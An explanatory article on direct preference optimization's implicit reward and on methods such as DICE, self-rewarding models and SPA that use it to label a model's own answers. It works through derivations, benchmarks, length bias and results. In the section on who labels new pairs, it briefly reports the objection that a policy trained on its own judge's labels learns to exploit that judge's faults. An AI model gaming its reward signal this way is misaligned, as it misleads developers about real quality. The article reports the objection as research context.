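# Training a language model further on its own DPO implicit rewards

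## What is a DPO implicit reward, and what does bootstrapping from it mean?

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one marked as better (the winner) and the other as worse (the loser). Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback, which first trains a separate network to score answers and then trains the language model to earn high scores. DPO skips the scoring network, but its results can still be used to score answers. Comparing the probabilities that the trained model and the model it started from assign to an answer gives a number that behaves like a reward, called the DPO implicit reward. In the literature, bootstrapping means using this reward to train the model further without new labels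 from people.

### From preferences to a reward

The derivation starts from a statistical model of choice that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It supposes that every answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score r(x, y), and that the probability of someone preferring y₁ to y₂ depends only on the gap between the two scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / [exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂)] = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

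where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^−u) is the logistic function. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 1 gives about 73%. To estimate the scores, developers usually take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs a single number, and fit it so that the choices in the preference data become as probable as possible. The result is an explicit reward model.

Developers then train the language model, which this literature calls the policy and writes π, to produce high-scoring answers while staying close to a fixed reference model π_ref. The objective is to maximise

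E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy among answers on which the reward model is still accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring texts.

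This objective has a known exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Z(x) is the sum of all these products, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Since the sum runs over every possible answer, computing it is impractical. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

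r(x, y) = β log [π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x),

and here Z depends on the prompt alone. Subtract the rewards of two answers to the same prompt and it cancels:

r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β log [π*(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)] − β log [π*(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)].

The Bradley-Terry model depends only on this difference. DPO therefore replaces π* with π_θ, the policy being trained, and minimises −log σ(difference) over the preference pairs, with the winner as y₁ and the loser as y₂. The term β log [π_θ(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] is the implicit reward of an answer, and the difference between two such terms is the implicit reward margin.

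Because the implicit reward drops Z(x), it can only be used to compare answers to the same prompt. An implicit reward of 0.3 for an answer to one prompt and 0.1 for an answer to another does not show which answer is better. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, state more generally that preference data determine a reward only up to a term that depends on the prompt. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function that fits the Bradley-Terry model has a log-ratio of this kind that induces the same preferences among answers to the same prompt.

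### Scoring two answers

A language model assigns a probability to each token of an answer, and the log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities. Scoring an answer means computing this sum under both models. Suppose β = 0.1 and two answers to one prompt have the following log-probabilities, in natural logarithms.

| | log π_θ | log π_ref | Difference | Implicit reward |
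|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | −42 | −45 | +3 | 0.3 |
| Answer B | −30 | −29 | −1 | −0.1 |

The margin is 0.4, and σ(0.4) is about 0.60, so the trained model predicts that a judge would choose A over B about 60% of the time. A therefore becomes the winner of the new pair. With β = 1, the margin would be 4 and the predicted probability 98%, but A would still be the winner.

The trained model would write B about 160,000 times as often as A, but A scores higher because the implicit reward measures the change in probability since the start of DPO. Training made A twenty times more probable and B nearly three times less probable. A reward without the reference model would rank B higher. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), a theoretical study of models that learn from their own scores, defines the reward this way, as the plain log-probability log π(y|x). Plain log-probability reinforces answers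 that are already likely under the model, whereas the ratio of trained to reference probability removes whatever made an answer likely before preference training began.

The identity between reward and log-ratio is exact only for π*, the perfect optimiser of the KL-regularised objective, and no one has π*. Han and colleagues describe the trained policy as a maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the model in the available family that makes the observed labels most probable. With few pairs, noisy labels or unfinished optimisation, the log-ratio will differ from the reward that produced the labels, and nobody can tell by how much from the log-ratio alone.

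### Repeated rounds and fresh answers

Ordinary DPO makes use of a fixed set of pairs. Iterative DPO repeats the training on new ones:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Score every answer.
3. Pair the highest-scoring answer, as winner, with the lowest-scoring one, as loser.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs and go back to step 1 with the updated model.

The listing in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) follows this pattern, with eight answers per prompt.

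The case for sampling fresh answers from the current model is that a fixed dataset mostly contains text from other models. Training on that text shifts the probability of answers the current model would seldom give, and does little to correct the mistakes it does make. But the best of the model's own samples is an answer it can already produce. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also gives a theoretical argument that updating both the reference model and the source of the answers shifts the trained policy towards regions that may hold higher-reward answers.

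Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, tested this by having one trained preference model, PairRM, label every pair, whether the answers came from a static dataset or from the model under training (on-policy samples). The score was the length-controlled win rate on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, roughly the percentage of comparisons that a model wins against GPT-4 Turbo after correcting for answer length. Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 27.7 after a first round on static data. A second round on static data left it at 27.8, while a second round on its own fresh answers raised it to 40.6. Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, rose from 20.8 to 23.8 with static data and to 33.3 with fresh answers. Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, rose from 6.0 to 6.4 with static data but fell to 4.9 with its own answers.

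The order of the training data also mattered. In the first round, Zephyr gained more from static pairs (8.1 to 20.8) than from its own samples (8.1 to 13.7). Sun and colleagues explain that a model first needs varied examples to learn the preferences, and only later benefits from high-quality answers close to its own. By this explanation, Phi-2 never left the first stage. Bootstrapping from implicit rewards always begins after a DPO round on labelled data, the point when Llama-3 and Zephyr benefited from fresh answers. However, the result doesn't show whether a model can learn from its own labels, because these labels came from PairRM, a separate model.

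### Who labels the new pairs

Step 2 of the loop needs a labeller. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) lists the candidates as an explicit reward model, a language model prompted to act as judge, and the implicit reward.

An explicit reward model scores each answer in one pass. Its developers must train it first, commonly on many preference pairs, and it then stays frozen while the policy changes. According to *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024), the earliest work to use the name iterative DPO (Xu and colleagues, 2023) relied on a fixed external reward model.

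Yuan and colleagues replaced it by prompting the policy to judge its own answers. They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples from the Open Assistant dataset and 1,630 examples of how to grade an answer. In each round the model wrote four answers to a prompt and graded each out of five, with points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. The researchers averaged three gradings per answer, paired the best answer with the worst and discarded ties. This gave 3,964 pairs for the first DPO round and 6,942 for the next.

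The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 9.9% before the first DPO round to 15.4% after it and 20.4% after the next. Over the same period, its average answer grew from 1,092 to 2,552 characters. The win rates are not corrected for length, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain may come from verbosity. Gains in mathematics and reasoning were small. The model also became slightly better at judging, although no round trained it to do so. Its rankings of answer pairs matched human rankings 78.7% of the time at the start and 81.7% at the end.

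The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes Meta-Rewarding, a successor method, as a response to the objection that the loop improves the answers but neglects the judge, so label quality stalls and the policy learns to exploit the judge's faults. A gain of three percentage points over two rounds neither confirms nor refutes this objection. Prompted judges are also sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Before any training in grading, the fine-tuned Llama 2 model agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time with Yuan and colleagues' prompt and 26.6% with another five-point prompt from earlier work.

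Judges also favour long answers. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) took 23 answers that contained a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of that list. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each rated the padded version higher in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in 8.7%.

Labelling with the implicit reward requires no grading prompt and no generated text. Each answer needs one pass through the trained model and one through the reference model, and ties are rare because the scores are continuous. However, developers must keep the reference model and, after several rounds, decide which earlier model to use as the reference. The score also exists only after a first DPO round, so the method needs some labelled pairs to start. Any errors in the ratio after that round carry over into the new labels. Chen and colleagues, whose method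 DICE labels a model's own answers in this way, call the implicit reward an imperfect proxy for human preferences.

### Bootstrapping and its uses

Bootstrapping means using the implicit reward that a model learned from one set of preference pairs, the seed data, to improve the same model or its output without further outside feedback. Rafailov and colleagues asked at the end of their DPO paper whether a DPO-trained policy could label its own answers and so use prompts that nobody had annotated.

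The implicit reward is most often used to label a winner and a loser among newly sampled answers for another round of DPO. *DeDPO* (2026) extends this idea from text to diffusion models, which generate images. It works with few human labels and uses the sign and size of the margin in place of the missing ones.

In filtering, developers use the margin to choose which existing pairs to train on, because it indicates how clearly the model separates the two answers. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) treats the margin as a measure of how difficult a pair is.

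Reranking does not change the model's weights. The model answers a prompt n times, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. This procedure, called best-of-n, has mostly used explicit reward models, as in the DPO paper's baseline, which drew up to 128 answers per prompt. Using the implicit reward instead removes the need for a separate reward model, but the system still has to sample n answers and must now run the reference model alongside the trained one for every user request.

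### The measures and the data

Most studies of these methods report results on AlpacaEval 2, a set of 805 instructions. For each instruction, a GPT-4 Turbo judge compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo and outputs the probability that the tested model's answer is better. The raw win rate is the average of these probabilities as a percentage, so a model identical to the baseline scores 50.

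Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily answer length changes this win rate. When they told the baseline model to be concise, its raw win rate fell from 50.0% to 22.9%, and when they told it to give as much detail as possible, the rate rose to 64.3%. To correct for length, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts with terms for the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction, then set the length term to zero and recomputed the win rate. The length-controlled win rates for the same two prompts were 41.9% and 51.6%. The length-controlled rate had a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models, compared with 0.94 for the raw rate.

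*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduces Arena-Hard, which uses 500 demanding prompts drawn from 200,000 that Chatbot Arena users had submitted. A judge model compares each answer with one from a strong baseline on a five-point scale, then repeats the comparison with the order of the answers swapped. The score is again a win rate.

Zheng and colleagues' MT-Bench has 80 multi-turn questions in eight categories, including writing, mathematics and coding, and GPT-4 grades the answers out of 10. In Li and colleagues' comparison of twenty leading models, MT-Bench separated only 22.6% of model pairs with confidence, against 83.2% for length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 and 87.4% for Arena-Hard. Successive rounds of the same model are very similar, so a small rise on MT-Bench between rounds is weak evidence of improvement.

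The seed data usually come from *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023), which contains 63,967 instructions, each answered by four models picked at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and researchers use these scores to choose the preferred and rejected answers. No person labelled the answers, although Chen and colleagues, who draw their seed data from UltraFeedback, refer to human preference data. A model trained on this data therefore learns GPT-4's preferences, and the benchmarks measure it with judges from the GPT-4 family. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 agrees with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agree with each other, which makes it a reasonable stand-in for human raters. But if GPT-4 has a preference that people don't share, for a certain style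 or layout for instance, both training and evaluation would still reward that preference.

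## How does DICE make a DPO-trained model label its own answers?

Chen and colleagues built DICE, short for "self-alignment with DPO ImpliCit rEwards", on the iterative DPO loop, using the implicit reward to label answers. They released a first version in June 2024 and published a revised one at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The method needs a language model that has already gone through one round of DPO, the model that entered that round, and some of the preference pairs from it. Chen and colleagues also penalise long answers and mix some seed data into every round. Without these additions, one of their two test models gained no more from a round on its own labelled answers than from another round on the old pairs.

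### One round, step by step

Let π₀ be the model after the initial DPO round and π₋₁ the model before it. Here π₋₁ is a supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model, trained to imitate example answers before any preference training. The first DICE round turns π₀ into π₁, and the second turns π₁ into π₂. Each round starts from the "current" model, and the "previous" model is the one before that in the sequence.

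1. Sample 16 answers to each prompt from the current model.
2. Compute the implicit reward of each answer, with the previous model as the reference. Subtract a penalty of α for every character in the answer.
3. For each prompt, keep the answer with the highest score as the winner and the one with the lowest as the loser. Discard the other fourteen.
4. Repeat step 3 with other values of α until winners and losers have about the same average length.
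5. Build a training set in which a share γ of the pairs comes from the seed data and the rest from step 4.
6. Run DPO on this set, with the current model as both the starting point and the reference. The result enters the next round as the current model.

The sixteen samples are useful only if they differ, so Chen and colleagues drew each with its own random seed, at temperature 0.9 for Llama 3 and 0.7 for Zephyr (a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more frequent). For Zephyr, they also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together hold 90% of the probability.

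Step 3 reduces sixteen scores to one comparison between two answers. DPO receives only which of the two scored higher, so a pair with a wide margin counts the same as a pair that almost ties.

The reference model for the implicit reward in step 2 changes each round. The first round compares π₀ with π₋₁, which measures what the model learned from the seed data. The second compares π₁ with π₀, which measures only what the first DICE round changed. A reward measured against the previous model can rank answers differently from one measured against the original SFT model. Suppose the initial DPO round raised the log-probability of answer P by 14 and that of answer Q by 7, and the first DICE round then raised them by a further 2 and 5. Relative to the original SFT model, P has gained 16 and Q has gained 12. Relative to the previous model, P has gained 2 and Q has gained 5, so DICE would mark Q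 as the better answer. The preferences in the seed data therefore affect the second round's labels only through the first round's training set.

Because step 6 resets the reference, the model and its reference are identical at the first training step. Every implicit reward is therefore zero, and the predicted probability that the winner beats the loser is 50% for every pair, including seed pairs that the model had already learned to separate. All pairs then contribute fully to the weight updates again. If the reference stayed at π₋₁, pairs with an already wide margin would contribute little.

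### The length penalty

Step 2 ranks answers by

r_LR(x, y; α) = β log [π_current(y|x) / π_previous(y|x)] − α|y|,

where |y| is the length of the answer in characters. Reinforcement-learning researchers call such a hand-written addition to a reward "reward shaping". Chen and colleagues introduced it after they looked at the pairs that the plain implicit reward produced in Zephyr's first round. The winners were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losers. In the seed data, the length differences between winner and loser spread almost evenly around zero.

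Chen and colleagues attribute the bias to annotators who favour verbose answers, and add that self-training compounds it because each round reinforces the long answers that the last one preferred. But the seed pairs are almost balanced in length, so the annotators are an unlikely source of a gap of a thousand characters. Part of the cause is probably that the log-ratio of an answer is a sum over its tokens. When the answer comes from the current model, each token adds a positive amount on average, because a model's samples have at least as high an expected log-probability under that model as under any other. A long answer has more of these terms than a short one, so its log-ratio tends to be higher whatever its quality.

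To see how the penalty changes the labels, suppose the current model has written three answers to a prompt, with log-ratios of 14, 25 and 5 and lengths of 900, 1,900 and 350 characters. The scores below leave out β for simplicity.

| Answer | Log-ratio | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 0.012 | Score at α = 0.023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 characters | 14 | 14 | 3.2 | −6.7 |
| 1,900 characters | 25 | 25 | 2.2 | −18.7 |
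| 350 characters | 5 | 5 | 0.8 | −3.05 |
| Winner / loser | | 1,900 / 350 | 900 / 350 | 350 / 1,900 |
| Length gap | | +1,550 | +550 | −1,550 |

With no penalty, the longest answer wins and the shortest loses. At a penalty of 0.012, the middle answer wins because it gained the most log-probability per character. At 0.023, the penalty is larger than the gain per character of all three answers, so each additional character lowers the score. The shortest answer then wins and the longest loses.

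No value of α brings the gap for this prompt to zero. As α rises, the gap jumps from +1,550 to +550, then to −1,000 and then to −1,550. DICE therefore uses one α for the whole dataset, chosen to bring the average gap over thousands of prompts close to zero. That average also moves in jumps, so it has no slope for an optimiser to follow. Chen and colleagues instead used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the values tried so far and uses it to pick the next one. For Zephyr's first round, this gave α = 0.023, which brought the average gap from 1,031 characters to −21.

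In the first version of the paper, Chen and colleagues use this search to minimise the average of the absolute length gaps, but in the published version they minimise the absolute value of the average gap. Two pairs with gaps of +1,000 and −1,000 give 1,000 by the first measure and 0 by the second. A dataset with an average gap of −21 can therefore still contain many pairs of very unequal length if their gaps largely cancel out.

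#### Which scale does 0.023 belong to?

In the formula, β multiplies the log-ratio before the penalty is subtracted. The ranking depends only on α/β, so the effect of a given α depends heavily on whether the scoring program applies β. In the example, with β = 0.1 and α = 0.012, the scores would be −9.4, −20.3 and −3.7, and the shortest answer would score highest instead of the middle one. Chen and colleagues tried β values of 0.01 and 0.1 in their DPO rounds. They released their code on GitHub, but the README, sail-sg's *Bootstrapping with DPO Implicit Rewards (DICE)* (2024), doesn't state the scale of α.

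The penalty of 0.023 per character very likely applies to the unscaled log-ratio, although this is an inference from its size. An English token has roughly four characters, so the penalty comes to about 0.09 per token. When winners and losers balance in length, the penalty must roughly cancel what a longer answer gains from its extra tokens. On the unscaled ratio, that means the current model makes each extra token about 10% more probable than the previous model did, which is unremarkable for a round of DPO. If the ratio were first multiplied by β = 0.1, each extra token would have to be about 2.5 times as probable, and with β = 0.01 about 10,000 times. Rerunning the search will find a suitable α on either scale, but copying 0.023 into a program that applies β would probably produce a dataset in which the shortest answer almost always wins.

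### Mixing in the seed data

The second addition, experience replay, comes from continual learning, which studies networks that train on a sequence of tasks and tend to forget the earlier ones. Chen and colleagues expected a similar problem here. The implicit reward labels imperfectly (its choices matched GPT-4o's on 69.8% of 500 pairs), and a model trained only on its own labels might drift from what it learned from the seed data. They also cite earlier reinforcement learning work in which programs improved faster when they learned from a fixed set of demonstrations as well as their own experience.

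With γ = 0.5, half of a round's pairs are seed pairs and half are new. The seed labels come from GPT-4's scores, but other models wrote the seed answers. The current model wrote the new answers, but their labels come from the implicit reward, which is noisier than GPT-4's scores. Reusing the seed pairs adds no new information, since the model already trained on them in its initial DPO round.

### The experiments and the main results

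Chen and colleagues tested DICE on two models, Zephyr-7B-beta, which is based on Mistral 7B, and Llama-3-8B-DPO, which is based on Meta's 8-billion-parameter base Llama 3. Both had been trained with supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO on UltraFeedback. For the bootstrapping rounds, they drew about 10,000 pairs from UltraFeedback at random and used the prompts to generate about 160,000 new answers per round. From the old and new pairs they assembled 9,600 for training, enough for 300 steps of 32 pairs each, and used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. They ran two rounds on eight Nvidia A100 processors. The model card *Llama-3-Base-8B-DICE-Iter1*, for the released weights of the first Llama 3 round, describes the training data as synthetic.

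They compared DICE with three other ways to continue from the same starting point:

- Offline DPO goes on training on the seed pairs with the reference model fixed.
- Offline DPO with a new reference does the same but resets the reference from round to round, which makes it DICE with γ = 1.
- The prompted judge follows Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding approach, with the current model grading its own answers.

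The table gives the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (AE2), the average answer length in characters (taken from the paper's first version), and the score on Arena-Hard (AH).

| Method | Zephyr AE2 | Zephyr length | Zephyr AH | Llama 3 AE2 | Llama 3 length | Llama 3 AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 12.69 | 1,444 | 10.17 | 18.20 | – | 22.32 |
| Offline DPO, round 1 | 13.40 | 1,544 | 14.13 | 20.22 | 1,750 | 24.78 |
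| Offline DPO, round 2 | 4.96 | 2,178 | 1.89 | 21.04 | 1,761 | 24.04 |
| Offline DPO, new reference, round 1 | 13.40 | 1,544 | 13.10 | 22.29 | 1,775 | 22.2 |
| Offline DPO, new reference, round 2 | 4.58 | 2,296 | 5.15 | 22.50 | 1,737 | 23.55 |
| Prompted judge, round 1 | 15.36 | 2,572 | 13.96 | 20.30 | 2,029 | 26.46 |
| Prompted judge, round 2 | 14.14 | 2,916 | 13.47 | 21.80 | 2,051 | 27.99 |
| DICE, round 1 | 19.03 | 1,848 | 18.15 | 25.08 | 2,201 | 33.52 |
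| DICE, round 2 | 20.71 | 1,879 | 18.45 | 27.55 | 2,427 | 39.13 |

Over two rounds, DICE raised the length-controlled win rate by 8.02 points for Zephyr and 9.35 points for Llama 3. About three quarters of each gain came in the first round, and a third round lowered both models' scores. On Arena-Hard, Zephyr gained only 0.3 points in the second round, well within that benchmark's margin of error, while Llama 3 gained another 5.6.

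Some of the gain over the starting model does not depend on self-labelling. Llama 3 reached 22.50 by continuing DPO on the old pairs alone, with a fresh reference model, so the generated answers and their labels account for about 5 of its 9.35 points. For Zephyr, they account for about 7 of 8.02 points.

Raw win rates rose further, and Llama 3's doubled from 15.50% to 30.99%. But its answers also grew to 2,427 characters, and the length correction removes much of the advantage of longer answers. Chen and colleagues took the Llama 3 starting model's scores from the researchers who had trained it instead of running that evaluation themselves, which makes the size of the improvement a little less certain.

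A second round of offline DPO lowered Zephyr's score to 4.96, far below where it started. Chen and colleagues attribute the drop to stale data and overfitting, and claim more generally that repeated training on a fixed dataset makes a model worse. Their results support this only for Zephyr, since Llama 3's score held steady or improved slightly under the same treatment.

#### How strong is the prompted judge as a rival?

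The judge raised Zephyr's score in the first round but helped Llama 3 only a little. Chen and colleagues suspect that the judge's coarse scale limited the gain. The judge grades in whole numbers from 0 to 5, so at least three of any sixteen answers must share a grade, and when most answers are good, it can barely distinguish them. They applied no length penalty to these labels because their search found that any positive α made the length balance worse. Zephyr's answers still doubled in length, to 2,916 characters, when it was trained on the judge's labels.

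This baseline is weaker than the method it is based on. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned their self-rewarding model on examples of grading before using it as a judge, whereas Chen and colleagues gave the same grading prompt to DPO-trained models without that training. The comparison therefore supports the implicit reward over an untrained judge but does not test it against a trained one. The first version of the paper also makes the judge look better than the published version does, because it reports Zephyr's first-round scores in the opposite order, with 17.81 as the length-controlled win rate and 15.36 as the raw win rate. The published order is more plausible, since length control usually lowers the score of a model that writes long answers, and this one averages 2,572 characters per answer.

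#### A different judge for Arena-Hard

For Arena-Hard, Chen and colleagues saved money by replacing the usual GPT-4 judge with Mistral-Large-Instruct-2407, an openly available model with 123 billion parameters. DICE also scored higher than every rival on this benchmark, for both models. Using another company's judge reduces the concern that GPT-4's preferences shape both the seed labels and the scores, but does not remove it, because language models from different companies may well favor the same style of answer.

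Chen and colleagues also compared their models with others on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard of the time. The Llama 3 model scored 27.55, above Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B (22.92) and Google's Gemini Pro (24.38) but below an early GPT-4 (30.18). It scored only slightly higher than a Mistral model from the company Snorkel (26.39), which was also trained with iterative DPO but using labels from the external model PairRM. The ranking covers a single benchmark of general instructions, which Chen and colleagues also used to choose their settings.

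### What each addition contributes

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr for one round with and without seed data, at three strengths of the length penalty, to separate the effects of the two.

| Seed share γ | Penalty α | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| 0 | 0.023 | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |
| 0 | 0.046 | 14.40 | 9.08 | 876 |
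| 0.5 | 0 | 15.92 | 19.08 | 2,600 |
| 0.5 | 0.023 | 19.03 | 17.67 | 1,848 |
| 0.5 | 0.046 | 14.91 | 10.80 | 1,185 |

Without the length penalty or replay, Zephyr scored 13.32, compared with 12.69 at the start and 13.40 after a round of offline DPO. The labels from the plain implicit reward mainly taught the model to write more. The length penalty alone raised the score by 5.56 points and replay alone raised it by 2.60, but adding replay to the penalty raised it by only another 0.15.

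Replay's 2.60-point gain must come from better answers, not from seed pairs of balanced length diluting the long winners. With the length penalty off, the model averaged 2,570 characters per answer without replay and 2,600 with it, so replay did not shorten its answers.

Doubling the penalty to 0.046 erased almost all of the gain from the best penalty. Without replay, answers shrank to 876 characters, from 1,444 for the starting model, and the raw win rate fell to 9.08. The penalty therefore works well only in a fairly narrow range, though the balancing search found the best value without using any benchmark scores. Even at that value, Zephyr's answers grew during the round, to 1,848 characters with replay and 2,109 without. Balancing the average length of chosen and rejected answers removes the direct reward for length but does not keep the model's answers at their previous length.

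Chen and colleagues then varied γ over both rounds. The best length-controlled win rates were 20.71 for Zephyr, at γ = 0.5, and 27.55 for Llama 3, at γ = 0.1. Without seed data, Zephyr's best score over the two rounds was 18.88, the same as after the first round alone, which implies that the second round brought no improvement. Replay therefore seems to matter for Zephyr mainly in the second round, when the labels come from a model that has already trained on its own labels. Llama 3 scored 26.93 without replay, almost as high as with it. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger model's better answers, which leave less for the seed data to correct.

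### Other ways to use the same reward

#### Penalizing length in the loss

Earlier in 2024, Park and colleagues had proposed a length penalty for DPO that is part of the training loss. It leaves the labels unchanged and counteracts the pull towards long answers during training. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on Zephyr's first round without seed data. For the loss-based approach, they trained on the uncorrected pairs with the length-regularised DPO loss, at two penalty strengths that Park and colleagues had suggested.

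| Approach | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 13.32 | 15.37 | 2,570 |
| Penalty in the loss, 0.02 | 16.30 | 19.16 | 2,629 |
| Penalty in the loss, 0.05 | 16.03 | 16.14 | 2,030 |
| Penalty in the labels (DICE) | 18.88 | 19.31 | 2,109 |

The length penalty in the loss did not shorten the answers at its weaker setting. At the stronger setting, it brought them to about the same length as DICE's, but the win rate was nearly 3 points lower. This is probably because the penalty has to counteract training pairs that already label the long answer as the winner, whereas DICE picks a different winner from the same sixteen answers before training starts. Each penalty strength also needs its own training run, while DICE can try many values of α on stored scores. Chen and colleagues tested only two strengths, so they may have missed a better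 one.

#### Other loss functions

DICE produces ordinary preference pairs, so other training methods can use them. Chen and colleagues tried three on the first-round Zephyr dataset. IPO replaces DPO's loss with a squared error that pulls the margin towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit. KTO trains on answers labelled individually as desirable or undesirable, so it does not need pairs. A hinge loss stops widening the margin once it reaches a set size. The table gives length-controlled win rates after training on the seed pairs alone and on DICE's mixed pairs.

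| Loss | Seed pairs only | DICE pairs |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 13.40 | 19.03 |
| IPO | 14.83 | 18.51 |
| KTO | 13.92 | 14.88 |
| Hinge | 13.51 | 15.92 |

All four losses did better on DICE's data, so the new pairs help even without the DPO loss. The gain ranged from 5.63 points for DPO to less than one for KTO. IPO came close to DPO, but its answers grew to an average of 2,729 characters, even though the penalty had removed the length gap from the training data. The prompted judge's labels also led to long answers, which suggests that balanced pairs control length only for some combinations of labels and loss. Only DPO with its implicit reward carries over naturally into a second round, because the updated policy can immediately score the next answers. Chen and colleagues leave to future work whether models trained with KTO or IPO could score answers equally well.

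#### Reinforcement learning on the implicit reward

The implicit reward can also be used without pairs. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual algorithm in reinforcement learning from human feedback, updates the model directly towards answers with a high score. Chen and colleagues built the scorer from Zephyr and its SFT model, then used PPO to train Zephyr on the scores with the recommended settings of OpenRLHF, an open-source training library. The length-controlled win rate rose from 12.69 to 13.32, the same as for DICE without its two additions, whereas one round of DICE had reached 19.03. The raw win rate fell from 10.71 to 8.55. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might help PPO and that they lacked the resources for it. Their result is therefore weak evidence about PPO in general, but it shows that the implicit reward can't simply replace an explicit reward model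 in a standard pipeline.

### Settings tuned on the test

Chen and colleagues chose β and γ using scores on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark on which they also report their main results. They tuned β this way for every method, separately for each model, between 0.01 and 0.1. For DICE they also tuned γ, trying five values for Zephyr and six for Llama 3. The extra settings gave DICE more chances to score well by luck, so part of its lead on AlpacaEval 2 could come from selection.

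Chen and colleagues also tested DICE on Arena-Hard, keeping the settings from AlpacaEval 2 without further tuning. After two rounds, DICE led the next best method, the prompted judge, by 11.1 points for Llama 3, and it led the best round of any rival by about 4 points for Zephyr. Choosing settings on AlpacaEval 2 cannot easily explain gaps this large on another benchmark with another judge.

They then used each benchmark in turn as a validation set to choose γ, and tested that choice on the other.

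| Seed share γ | Zephyr AE2 | Zephyr AH | Llama 3 AE2 | Llama 3 AH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.88 | 17.6 | 26.93 | 39.1 |
| 0.10 | – | – | 27.55 | 39.1 |
| 0.25 | 17.87 | 16.1 | 24.78 | 33.3 |
| 0.50 | 20.71 | 18.4 | 23.59 | 32.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.90 | 14.9 | 22.57 | 27.4 |
| 1.00 | 13.40 | 13.0 | 22.50 | 24.5 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the γ chosen on either benchmark is always the best on the other. The table supports this for large shares of seed data, since scores fall for both models on both benchmarks when γ goes above 0.5. The evidence is weaker for small shares. For Llama 3, no replay and 10% replay tie at 39.1 on Arena-Hard. For Zephyr, the Arena-Hard scores at 0 and 0.5 differ by only 0.8 points, with 95% confidence intervals of about 1.5 points either side, and the dip at 0.25 looks like noise. Each setting also has results from only one training run, so the variation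 between runs is unknown. The evidence that a model should train mostly on its own newly labelled answers is stronger for Llama 3 than for Zephyr, and the evidence that some seed data must stay in the mix comes largely from Zephyr's second round on AlpacaEval 2.

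## How far can a small set of human labels be stretched?

Both models in the DICE experiments had trained on all of UltraFeedback, about 60,000 labelled pairs, before they labelled any of their own answers. In *Aligning Large Language Models with Self-generated Preference Data*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) tried a similar idea with only 2,000 labelled pairs, 3.3% of the dataset. They renamed the method Spread Preference Annotation (SPA) when they published the paper under that title at ICLR 2025. SPA trains a weak model on those pairs, then uses that model's implicit reward to label answers to 58,000 further prompts.

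Kim and colleagues describe the seed labels as human, although GPT-4 produced UltraFeedback's scores. They simulate a shortage of labels by hiding the rest. This setup favours their method because the unlabelled prompts come from the same collection as the labelled ones. A hospital whose doctors had judged 2,000 pairs of responses, for example, might struggle to find 58,000 similar prompts.

### One round of SPA

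SPA starts from a version of Mistral 7B that had gone through supervised fine-tuning on UltraChat, a large set of chat conversations, but no preference training. Call this model π_init. Three passes of DPO over the seed pairs turn it into π₀. Kim and colleagues then split the remaining prompts into sets of 8,000, 20,000 and 30,000, one for each of three rounds, and discarded the answers and labels that came with them. Round i has four steps:

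1. Sample two answers to each new prompt from the latest model, π_{i−1}, at temperature 0.7 and with at most 300 tokens each.
2. Compute the implicit reward of both answers, with π_init as the reference model.
3. Mark the answer with the higher reward as the winner.
4. Run DPO on the new pairs for one pass, with π_{i−1} as both the starting point and the reference.

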